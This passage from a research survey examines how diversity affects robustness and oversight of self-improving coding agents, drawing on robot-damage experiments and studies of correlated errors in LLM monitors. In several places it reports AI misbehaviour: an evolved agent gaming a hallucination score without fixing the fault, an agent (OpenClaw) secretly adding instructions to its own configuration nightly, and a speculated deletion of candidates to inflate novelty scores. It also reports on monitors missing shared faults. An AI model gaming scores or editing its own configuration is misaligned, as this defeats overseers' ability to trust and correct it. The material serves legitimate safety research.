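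Long trials don't favour variety on every problem. In *Selecting for Selection*, Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021) trained selection rules on the average score of the final population. Their strongest rules generally favoured novel candidates early and high scorers later. On a simple problem with no deceptive peaks, though, the learned rule was greedy, and the final population had a perfect score and no novelty. A good rule should do this if variety has no further use.

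Both methods need far more runs than would be practical for a self-improving agent. Frans and colleagues judged rules on 200,000 complete runs per problem, and Faldor and colleagues used about a billion. Each of those runs took little compute, unlike a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. One option is to train a rule on problems that need little compute and then give it to the agent. The rule that Faldor and colleagues trained on mathematical test functions also worked on robots, but nobody has tried it on agents that edit code.

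### Variety that exists only in the measure

A rule that rewards novelty can look successful without preserving different strategies. In one Organon run, a program's survival depended on its hit rates for five datasets and its execution time. Hit rates were rounded to three decimal places, so near-duplicates counted as different kinds. For example, 0.7071 and 0.7079 become 0.707 and 0.708, so two almost identical programs can each get a protected place. The agent reduced the precision to two decimals, which merges these two but still separates 0.704 from 0.706.

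Programs with different code can also do the same thing. On the GPU kernel task, three candidates had the same speedup of 18.95. The agent concluded that each had tested several plans internally and chosen the same one. On a contest task, it found that spreading attempts across the top candidates didn't make the ideas more varied.

Deleting candidates can also raise a novelty score. Suppose ten programs sit one unit apart on a line, and novelty is the distance to the nearest neighbour. Removing every second program doubles the average novelty but halves the number of programs. Faldor and colleagues noticed a related effect in MAP-Elites, where partly filled populations can inflate novelty scores. An agent that controls its archive and has to report high novelty could delete candidates to raise its score.

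A faulty diversity measure can also disable protection against convergence, even when the code that enforces it is still in place. On another kernel task, Organon's agent put every candidate in the same family because its detector counted code that never ran, so its procedure for combining different families never started. Faldor and colleagues deliberately produced a similar failure by replacing meaningful behaviour descriptors with random numbers. Their learned rule then did no better than a standard genetic algorithm.

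The failures in Organon look like mistakes by an agent trying to raise the task score, and the agent found and fixed several of them. An agent rewarded for novelty would have more reason to make superficial changes, or to edit the novelty measure if it could, but these experiments didn't test that prediction.

### Where to put the boundary

A fixed outer loop, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, is the safest way to preserve alternatives. *SelfSearch* (2026) also keeps any selection among versions separate from the agent's search. Its agent revises its whole repository using records of earlier self-modifications, without task scores. A fixed loop prevents the agent from deleting alternatives for a short-term gain, and it gives people a stable part to inspect. But if the loop's rule suits the task badly, the agent can't correct it.

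A compromise is to let the agent edit the loop but protect a minimum of diversity. EvoX and Organon already protect the record of old candidates, but neither guarantees that those candidates will be selected as parents. In Organon, the agent set the 15% reserve itself and could have removed it.

Even a permanent 15% reserve could give a rare strategy too few turns. In a run of 300 edits, the reserve is 45 turns. If 20 other agents share them equally and only one uses strategy B, B gets about two turns. If three neglected strategies, including B, share them equally, B gets 15. Dividing the turns by strategy protects B much better, but it needs a behaviour descriptor that recognises strategies and that the agent can't edit.

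None of these experiments tested a fully editable loop. Organon came closest, but its agent could not edit the scoring program or the record of old candidates. An agent that could edit everything could adapt to problems its designers missed, but it could also adopt a bad survival rule that deletes the candidates it needs to recover.

The results don't show which design performs best. Hyperagents that edited their selection rule scored somewhat lower than those using the handcrafted rule, though the difference was within the noise, while EvoX and Organon often beat systems with less adaptable rules. The argument for protecting a minimum of diversity is based mostly on reasoning about which mistakes an agent can undo. An agent can correct a bad selection rule later if the old versions still exist, but it can't recover versions it has deleted.

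## Robustness tests: what losing the alternatives costs

Deleting an old strategy may not hurt performance as long as conditions stay the same. The loss matters when the task, the model or the environment changes and the remaining strategy stops working. Robustness here means performance after such a change. A single strategy can be robust if it works under many conditions. Otherwise, the agent needs another strategy to switch to and a way to find out which one works.

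Experiments with damaged robots give the clearest evidence that stored alternatives help. Self-improving language-model agents keep much of their improvement when researchers change the task or the model, but the published tests don't show that the agents' archives are the reason.

### A robot with 13,000 gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot a repertoire of about 13,000 gaits. They built the repertoire in simulation with MAP-Elites, which kept the fastest gait in each cell of a grid. Each cell represents a combination of how much of the time each leg touches the ground. With five levels for each of six legs, the grid has 15,625 cells. Filling the grid took 40 million simulated trials and about two weeks on a 16-core computer.

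They then damaged the physical robot. The recovery algorithm received no diagnosis, only the measured speed of each gait that the robot tried. After every trial, it revised its predictions for the other gaits. After a single trial of gait χ, the prediction for gait x is approximately

$$\mu(x) = s(x) + k(x,\chi)\,\big[m(\chi) - s(\chi)\big]$$

where s is a gait's speed in simulation, m is its measured speed, and k is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot tries a gait with a simulated speed of 0.40 metres per second and manages only 0.05. The prediction for a gait with a similarity of 0.5 drops from 0.38 to about 0.21. An unrelated gait keeps its prediction of 0.35, so the robot tries that one next. One bad trial can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits. The search stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the highest remaining prediction.

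The table gives median speeds in metres per second, with 40 experiments per condition. The standard gait is a common hand-designed one.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found in the repertoire |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials. When the robot lost a middle leg, many of the gaits that still worked had barely used that leg.

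The comparison with the hand-designed gait shows that the robot recovered but not why, so Cully and colleagues removed parts of the method in simulation and tested six cases, each with a different leg missing. The table again gives median speeds.

| Search after the damage | 17 trials | 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random gaits from the repertoire | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Model-guided search of the repertoire, without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
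| Gradient search of the repertoire | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Model-guided search without a repertoire | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gradient search without a repertoire | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Gaits chosen at random from the repertoire reached 0.21 in 17 trials, while the methods without a repertoire reached at most 0.08 in 150 trials, so having the repertoire evidently mattered more than the method of searching it.

However, the methods without a repertoire started from random gaits. A robot that had narrowed to one strategy would at least start from a gait that worked before the damage. None of the comparisons included such a robot, so they probably overstate how much narrowing reduces robustness.

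### Recovering from a single gait

In *Nine Trials to Recover*, Zhang (2026) tested recovery from a single gait, though on very different robots. These were simulated soft robots made of small blocks. The damage disabled a fifth of the blocks that act as muscles. The search started from the robot's old gait and had nine trials to adjust its timing.

The search improved 69 of 75 robots, with each robot judged by the worse of two damage patterns. No robot could end up worse, because the search could always keep the old gait, so the size of the recovery is more informative than the number of robots improved. Among the 62 robots whose performance had dropped, the search recovered 66% of the total loss, and the median robot recovered 42% of its own loss.

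One robot ended up travelling much farther than it had before the damage, so its original gait can't have been well tuned, and some of the measured recovery may be ordinary improvement. The benchmark also doesn't compare this approach with using a repertoire. Still, it suggests that a robot with one gait and a good search method can recover from moderate damage.

*LocoFormer* (2025) uses a single policy that adapts as the robot moves. When the researchers turned a four-legged robot into a three-legged one, it first tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and walked after two or three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began to walk with large swings of the thighs.

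The policy clearly had more than one way of walking, even though it had no separate library of gaits to search. By analogy, a self-improving agent that has deleted its archive could still be robust if its one remaining version can change its approach when the usual one fails, which a count of stored versions would not show.

### When the repertoire lacks the answer

Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. They tried 14 kinds of joint damage, with 15 repertoires for each. The arm succeeded in every run with 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs with the other two, because the repertoires did not contain the movements that would have worked.

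The behaviour descriptor helps explain this. It recorded only where the gripper ended up, so the archive kept one arm position for each location and discarded other ways of reaching it. Sorting coding agents by which tasks they solve has the same weakness, because it discards agents that solve the same tasks in different ways.

A large repertoire can also contain fewer real alternatives than its size suggests. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with a repertoire of 4,096 skills. They compared it with a method that learns one way of walking and with DOMiNiC, which learns eight that must all score close to the best. The large repertoire did best under five of nine kinds of simulated damage and three of five kinds of real damage.

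When whole legs failed in simulation, DOMiNiC's eight skills did better than the repertoire from Grillotti and colleagues. Grillotti and colleagues point out that one neural network produces all the skills in their repertoire, so many of them rely on the same legs. Damage to those legs disables many skills at once.

The robot with the large repertoire already walked better than the single-skill robot before any damage, so having alternatives doesn't explain all of its lead afterwards. It did lose less performance overall across the different kinds of damage, but each real-world comparison used only two runs. Grillotti and colleagues also cite two earlier methods, SMERL and DOMiNO, that improve robustness by learning several solutions to the same task.

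Larger repertoires take longer to search. *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (Allard, 2022) reduced this search time by building complex skills from simpler ones. In the hardest mazes, a physical six-legged robot needed 43% fewer actions than with the best competing methods, and the approach had 78% fewer complete failures.

### Choosing from a repertoire

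A varied repertoire can still be useful after a change even if most of its policies fail. *AutoQD* (2025) reports how many policies in a population still work after a change in mass. A policy counts as successful if it earns at least 90% of the best return in the original environment, or at least 70% in a second test. The paper argues that a diverse population needs only some policies that adapt well. That standard is sensible for a repertoire, but it doesn't account for the effort of finding those policies.

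Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, measured how much the choice of gait matters. A simulated six-legged robot had 24 gaits and could try up to ten of them after part of a leg was lost or locked. Nobody reset the robot between trials, so a bad gait could leave it in a worse position for the next one.

Two selection methods chose from the same 24 gaits. The weaker one, which resembled the method of Cully and colleagues, used only each gait's performance on an undamaged robot. The stronger one used simulations of damaged robots to predict how well each gait would hold up over time, and it avoided gaits with uncertain predictions. The table compares each method with keeping the original gait, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The figures for the weaker method are calculated from the differences Kim reported.

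| Selection method | Final quality | Rate of very poor results |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | +0.086 | −17.6 points |
| Weaker | −0.020 | +10.2 points |

With the weaker method, the robot did slightly worse on average than if it had never tried an alternative. Having alternatives was harmful in this test unless the robot could choose well among them. But the stronger method had much more information, including the kind of damage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule. All 24 gaits were also variations on the best gait for the undamaged robot, so the repertoire was far less varied than a MAP-Elites grid.

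Trying alternatives can lower average quality even when the final choice is good. With locked joints, the original gait still worked fairly well. The stronger method found a better one, but average quality over the recovery period fell by 0.035 because the robot spent part of that time on worse gaits. This drop could be due to chance.

### What an entropy bonus protects against

An entropy bonus is another way to keep several choices available, and it comes with a proof of robustness. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that training with the bonus is equivalent to preparing for the worst case within a certain set of reward changes. For a single choice among n options, the equivalence is

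$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \gamma H(\pi) - \gamma\log n \;=\; \min_q\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r - \gamma\log(nq)\,\big]$$

where π is the policy, r is the reward, H(π) is the policy's entropy, γ is the strength of the bonus, and q is any probability distribution over the options. One can picture an adversary who chooses q. The adversary lowers the reward of every option whose q is above 1/n and raises the reward of every option whose q is below it. Since γ log n is a constant, the policy that does best with the bonus also has the best worst case.

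The adversary can lower any one reward by at most γ log n, which is often small. In the earlier example, strategy A scores 0.50, strategy B scores 0.45 and γ is 0.05, so the most it can lower either score is 0.035. A policy that always picks A has a worst-case score of 0.465. The best policy with the bonus picks A 73% of the time and has a worst-case score of 0.481.

If a software update made strategy A useless, its score would drop to 0, a change far outside what the guarantee covers. The policy would still pick A 73% of the time and average only 0.12, while an agent that switched to B would score 0.45. The bonus keeps B common enough for further training to reinforce it, but to recover fully, the agent has to train again or have some other way of switching.

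The 2019 paper also proves that, for any set of possible rewards, some reward function exists for which training with the bonus gives the most robust policy. In the proof, that function is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so writing it down requires solving the robustness problem first.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) extends the guarantee to limited changes in how the environment responds to actions. The proof requires a modified objective that takes the logarithm of the reward, so rewards must be positive, and adds the randomness of the environment's responses to the policy's entropy. A language model's individual actions are tokens, so neither proof implies that training will preserve a second strategy.

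Evidence from simulated control tasks is mixed. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares how three algorithms perform after the environment's dynamics change. One of them, SAC, trains for high entropy. Training on many versions of the environment could help all three, but none consistently benefited most, and too much variation sometimes hurt performance. The algorithms differ in many ways besides the entropy term, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

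### The Darwin Gödel Machine on new tasks and models

After running the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues moved its best agents to a benchmark or model that the search hadn't used.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested there with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
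| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested there with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, which scored 30.7% on the full benchmark. The Polyglot agent transferred much less well to SWE-bench, where it gained 4.5 points compared with 30 for the agent evolved there. In another run, an agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well on other programming languages as one evolved on all the languages.

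These results make it unlikely that the search found only tricks for one benchmark. The agents gained more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used in the search. Improvements such as editing by line instead of replacing whole files should help with many tasks and models.

The transfer tests don't show that diversity made the agents robust. Each test used one agent, without the rest of the archive. The archive may have helped the search find that agent, but the tests compare it with the starting agent. A search that always modifies its best agent might also have discovered line editing, and its final agent might have transferred just as well. Zhang and colleagues ran such a search in their ablations. Testing its best agent on Polyglot and with the other models would provide the missing comparison.

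Retesting the archive after a change of model would also be useful. The best agent under the old model may no longer be the best under the new one, and Wang and colleagues found that evolved agents fail some tasks that their starting agent could solve. If an older agent performed best after the change, the archive would have provided a benefit that keeping only the best agent couldn't.

### When strategies fail together

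Suppose an agent has three strategies, each of which fails on 10% of tasks. If the failures are independent, all three fail on 0.1% of tasks. If the strategies always fail on the same tasks, all three fail on 10%, so the agent is no more robust than it would be with one.

Coding agents that share a language model will usually fall somewhere in between. For example, suppose the model misreads 5% of task descriptions, which makes every strategy fail, and the strategies' other failures are independent. All three strategies then fail together on just over 5% of tasks, and adding more strategies wouldn't lower this below 5%. A monitor built on the same model might misread the same descriptions.

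The agent also has to recognise which strategy worked. If it picks one of three independent strategies at random, it still fails on 10% of tasks. If it instead tries them in turn until a test suite accepts a result, it fails on 0.1% of tasks when the suite is perfect. If the suite never rejects a correct result but accepts one wrong result in five, the agent fails on 2.2% of tasks, about 22 times as often.

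A damaged robot can test each gait fairly reliably by measuring its own speed. A coding agent can do the same for its strategies when the task comes with good tests, but on open-ended work it may have several useful strategies and no dependable way to choose among them.

### What a population solves and its best agent doesn't

In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much could be gained by always choosing the best evolved agent for each task. They compared the number of tasks that at least one agent in a population solved with the score of the best single agent.

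The researchers compared their own system, Population-Centered Evolution (PCE), with the group system of Weng and colleagues. PCE summarizes how all the agents so far handled a task, including what earlier edits achieved, and uses the summary to guide the next edit. Each run produced 20 agents, which they scored on 60 tasks. The table shows averages over two runs per system on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot.

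| Benchmark and system | Solved by at least one agent | Solved by the best agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, group system | 84.2% | 70.0% | 14.2 points |
| SWE-bench, PCE | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
| Polyglot, group system | 100% | 85.6% | 14.4 points |
| Polyglot, PCE | 100% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

Part of the gap comes from repeated attempts, so it overstates what a search loses by keeping only its best agent. If 20 identical agents each have a 20% chance of solving a task, at least one of them solves it 99% of the time. Population coverage resembles pass@k in this respect, with each agent contributing one attempt.

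Repeated tests of a single agent suggest that this effect is large. Yan and colleagues took the best agent from one run of the group system and tested it five times on the Polyglot tasks. It averaged 92.0% but solved every task at least once. One agent with five attempts therefore covered as much as the whole population. The Polyglot gap could exist even if all 20 agents used the same strategy. Measuring the value of having different agents would require comparing 20 agents that each try once with one agent that tries 20 times.

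PCE nearly closed the gap on Polyglot by producing better individual agents, and did so without much variety. Its best agents came from lineages that existed by the third generation, and in two of the three runs a single early agent was a parent of most or all later ones. The largest improvements also started from ordinary parents. Yan and colleagues conclude that PCE "does not rely on a diverse population". Records of what other agents tried were useful even when those agents weren't especially different.

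This concentration didn't visibly hurt performance on new tasks. PCE's selected Polyglot agent averaged 96.0% on the 60 tasks used during the search and scored 97.0% on the other 165. On SWE-bench, where the search used tasks from two software projects, PCE's selected agent averaged 70.3% both on those tasks and on tasks drawn from 12 projects, while the group system's agent fell from 66.3% to 65.3%. Both tests changed the tasks only mildly, since the new tasks are of the same kind as the old ones.

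Yan and colleagues also ran the PCE agent from Polyglot with seven other language models. It beat the starting agent with all of them, by 25.7 points on average. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the comparison is with the starting agent, so the result doesn't show whether the population made the improvements more robust.

Combining a population's successes in one agent removes the need to pick an agent for each task, but it also makes every task depend on the same design. If a later change broke a tool in that design, the search might need an older version that worked without the tool. PCE never deletes versions from its archive, so it could go back to one. The planted-bug experiment by Weng and colleagues tested repair, not a return to an archived agent. A closer match to the robot experiments would disable a tool that the best agent relies on, then compare a search that can return to its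 archive with one that can only repair that agent.

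## Oversight: case reports and arguments for and against diversity

Overseeing a self-improving agent means noticing when an edit introduces a fault, finding the cause and correcting it. People do part of this work, and monitors, usually other language models, do the rest. Convergence on one strategy could make oversight harder or easier, and there is very little direct evidence either way. A direct test would plant faults in populations with different numbers of strategies and count how many faults reviewers catch. The closest published experiments vary the tests or the monitors but not the population.

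Varied tests seem to help. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) compares suites of 30 test scenarios for an airline-service agent. A suite with only routine requests caught none of seven planted defects. Suites that also included unusual requests caught a defect in 6 of 140 trials, and five of those six caught the same one. In *FaultLens* (2026), choosing tests partly for their variety raised coverage of unfamiliar kinds of fault from 84.6% to 94.9% at the same testing budget. But a reviewer can run varied tests just as easily on an agent with one strategy as on a population with ten.

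### How convergence could hide problems

Li and colleagues point out that average scores can stay high during exploration collapse, so an overseer who watches only the average may not notice the loss of variety.

Convergence also removes alternatives that reviewers could compare. Suppose one agent rewrites whole files and another edits single lines. If their solutions to the same task behave differently, a reviewer who doesn't know the right answer can still tell that at least one is probably wrong. Two near-copies of one agent would tend to make the same mistake, so comparing their solutions often wouldn't reveal it.

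In a simulation from *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), nearly identical firms produced options so alike that evaluating ten of them was worth little more than evaluating one. The diversity of the population mattered about three times as much as the capacity to evaluate options. However, the simulation measured how well firms chose among options, so the results may not apply to reviewers, who look for faults.

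The comparison argument also assumes that different agents fail on different tasks. Agents in an archive usually share one language model, and the monitor may use the same model or one that makes many of the same mistakes.

### Measurements of shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. When one model graded others without an answer key, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

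*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

All nine judge models tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when accuracy was controlled for. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

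Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. If that trend continues, a stronger monitor could catch more faults overall, but a larger share of the faults it missed would be ones the agent also missed. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, and models have improved a lot since early 2025.

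Work from 2026 measures how much a panel of judges loses to shared mistakes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ̄, the panel carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to judges from seven model families. *SynthAVE* (2026) used it for a panel that checks product labels, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) for a set of open-weight judges.

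| Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Adding judges to the panel can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ̄, which is about 2.6 for Kohli's judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of this overlap may come from the choice of items. Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, and counted a judge as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators.

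A panel of judges with correlated errors can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its judges, though Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the whole panel. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family provided more information than adding a new prompt. A population of scaffolds around one model is probably more like a panel with different prompts. If so, it provides fewer independent checks than it has scaffolds, as in the earlier example where one model's misreadings made every strategy fail together.

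### Whether a different monitor helps

Choosing a monitor from another model family seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. If two monitors accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

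$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two monitors from the same family each miss 20% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of faults get past both. If replacing one with an equally accurate monitor from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, this share falls to 8.2%. Lowering each original monitor's miss rate to 15% at the same correlation of 0.36 reduces it further, to 6.8%. If the monitor from the new family misses 30% of faults, 10.8% get past both even at the lower correlation, which is worse than keeping the original pair.

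The measured effect was also small. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read the models' judgements from their internal activations. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the rate of shared misses from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but shared misses rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate of shared misses ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing a particular pair of monitors makes more sense than relying on the fact that they come from different companies.

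The models judged fixed claims rather than one another's work, where their errors may overlap more. The experiment also did not test the effect of varying the agents under review. Still, it weakens the argument that using models with different origins is enough to provide a good check.

Monitors can also agree on a mistake that no consistency test would reveal. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example, that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If a model accepts both, it has contradicted itself, and an overseer can detect this without an answer key. But if two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test cannot distinguish them from two models that are right.

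### The cost of inspecting many versions

Diversity also gives reviewers more to read. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, about 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code and therefore entered the archive. If reviewing one agent's edit takes half an hour, reviewing all 41 takes about 20 hours. A reviewer with time for only ten, chosen at random, would have a 24% chance of seeing any particular faulty edit.

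A reviewer who cares only about the agent that people will use can review only its ancestors. In the Darwin Gödel Machine run that Weng and colleagues examined, the best agent had nine ancestors, and reviewing them would take four and a half hours. A search that follows a single line could leave more to review. If it accepts 30 edits in a row, the reviewer has to understand 30 changes that build on one another.

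This shortcut works less well when branches share information. In the group system of Weng and colleagues, an agent learns from another branch's logs and edits, so a bad idea can reach the final agent from outside its ancestry. An unreviewed agent can also become a parent later, and reviewers then have to check the new lineage before anyone uses its descendants.

### The safety critique of open-ended search

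In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue more generally against unlimited variety. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new and learnable to an observer. Under their definition of novelty, if the observer stops learning at some point, there will always be later outputs that are harder for that observer to predict. A safety review at one time therefore can't cover everything the system will produce afterwards.

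They also argue that small early changes can make such a system develop very differently, which makes its results hard to reproduce or explain. For example, the eight runs by Cai and colleagues started from the same state and reached very different scores. A complete record shows which edits happened, but rerunning the search to test what caused a behaviour may give a different result.

The critique applies most directly to searches that reward novelty without limit. With a MAP-Elites grid, reviewers at least know in advance which dimensions the agents will vary along. Agents in the same cell can still behave in unexpected ways, and a search that has converged on one design can keep adding unexpected features to it.

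Sheth and colleagues describe a single agent, OpenClaw, that reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Keeping a second strategy would not have revealed the edit, but an alert on changes to the file could have.

Their proposals include limits on how much each new version may differ from the last, and lightweight monitors that screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable reviewers. They also accept that open-ended methods can expose weaknesses in other AI systems. Supporters of open-ended search share some of their concerns. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) calls for work on safety and open-endedness to proceed together.

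### A higher score without a repair

A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows how search can exploit a flawed score. The underlying model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, and described the result, when it hadn't. Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented this, with 2 as the best possible score, and ran the search for 150 iterations.

One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real progress on the fault. Another scored a perfect 2 without fixing it. The researchers traced the perfect score to a particular edit in the agent's recorded lineage and saw that the edit hadn't solved the problem. They had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when they left the code visible.

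Record-keeping exposed the false success, and the researchers could have found the same change in a single line of agents with the same record of edits. The archive helped by keeping the agent that scored 1.67, which a search that kept only its highest scorer would have discarded. The researchers could compare that agent with the false winner or continue from it.

Branching may also have helped the search find the exploit. The false winner was apparently the 114th agent, but it was only two edits away from the starting agent, so the search must have returned to an early version to produce it. More generally, if each strategy independently has a 5% chance of containing a way to cheat the score, a search that explores ten strategies has about a 40% chance of encountering at least one. Reviewers might welcome finding such flaws during testing, when they can still repair the score, but the higher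 chance is a hazard if nobody checks the winner.

Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and monitored the code changes, although no person had to approve an edit before the search continued. They found no sign of malicious behaviour, but warned that misalignment could grow over successive generations if the benchmark leaves out safety.

### Searching for safety as well as capability

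One response is to include safety in the score. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) evolved multi-agent scaffolds for language models and scored them on more than one objective. In the defensive mode, performance on safety benchmarks rose by 79.4% on average, while capability stayed the same or improved. In the adversarial mode, the search produced scaffolds with weak safety while also optimising capability.

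A search that scores agents on both capability and safety can keep versions that a search on capability alone would discard. Suppose one scaffold scores 0.8 for capability and 0.5 for safety, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. Neither is better on both counts, so the search can keep both, and people can choose the trade-off they want.

However, the 79.4% gain came from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much diversity contributed. The two modes also suggest that the objective matters, since the same kind of search produced safer scaffolds in one and weaker ones in the other. Rosser and Foerster want to find both kinds before deployment so that developers can learn from the weak ones. A safety benchmark can also have flaws, and an evolved scaffold might exploit them as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent exploited its score.

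### When an archive keeps an unsafe program in use

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how a safe program can become unsafe. The programs had to check permissions before acting. A language model edited them to reduce cost, often by reusing the result of an earlier check. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone could withdraw permission without triggering a new check. Many of the optimised programs kept acting without permission, while the original program, which checked every time, remained correct.

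In one experiment, the search used archive components from OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 runs, it kept selecting the same unsafe program through 100 edits, even though the archive also contained a correct one. The unsafe programs had scored well before a rule change, and the search kept using those old scores. After the researchers retested the stored programs, the search selected a correct one in all 48 runs. Three of those 48 programs still acted without permission on a separate set of tests.

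A further experiment with 72 runs separated the choice of which program to edit from the choice of which to use. The table shows how many runs ended with an unsafe program in use and how many of the 432 selections after the rule change were unsafe.

| Check before editing | Check before use | Runs ending unsafe | Unsafe programs edited | Unsafe programs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | Old scores | 22 | 47 | 132 |
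| Current tests | Old scores | 22 | 0 | 132 |
| Old scores | Current tests | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An archive can keep an unsafe program as a parent for new ones without putting it into use, as long as every program must pass current tests before use. This can help diversity, because a faulty program may contain something useful that a later edit can rescue. Excluding the program from the archive might lose that useful part, and would protect users no better than the tests do.

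Starting from a faulty parent can slow the repair, though. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had language models try to repair 42 failed programs in two ways. After six generations, 14 of the 42 runs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed program, compared with one when they edited the original correct program. The advantage of starting from the correct program varied by model, and one model repaired all its programs either way.

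### What a single lineage can do with good records

Most of the protections in these cases don't require several strategies. If a search follows one line for 100 edits and saves every version, a reviewer needs about seven tests to find the edit that introduced a fault. Each test checks the middle version of the remaining range and rules out half of it. The reviewer can then return to the version just before the fault. This works if the fault persists once it appears and a test can detect it.

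Returning to an earlier version can discard a lot of work if the fault appeared early. Going back from version 100 to version 19 loses 81 edits, although some may be easy to reapply. A diverse archive has an advantage here because a separate branch might preserve more of the progress, but only if that branch doesn't share the faulty design and performs well enough to use.

In the permission experiments, the original program was often a sufficient backup. When every new proposal failed its tests, one rule kept the current program running even though it had also failed, while another restored the original. Restoring the original ended the unsafe behaviour in every direct comparison and required only one stored copy. In a longer study, a rule that could return to any earlier version that passed the current tests ended with fully correct programs and cut running costs by more than 43%, excluding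 the cost of testing.

Records and rollback work only if the agent cannot alter them, which matters more once agents can rewrite their own selection rules. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends keeping safeguards outside the code that the agent can edit, and reviewing that code before use. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) also relies on people seeing everything the agent does, but warns that this would be inadequate if the agent also updated its model's weights. A reviewer can read a change to a prompt or a tool, but can tell little from a list of millions of altered weights about how the model will behave differently.

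Rollback also needs at least one earlier version that still works. In another test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a rule change made every stored program fail, and the system had to stop until the editor wrote a new one that passed. A more varied archive might have contained a program that survived the change, but the researchers didn't test this. Even a varied archive would have failed if all its programs relied on the same assumption about permissions.
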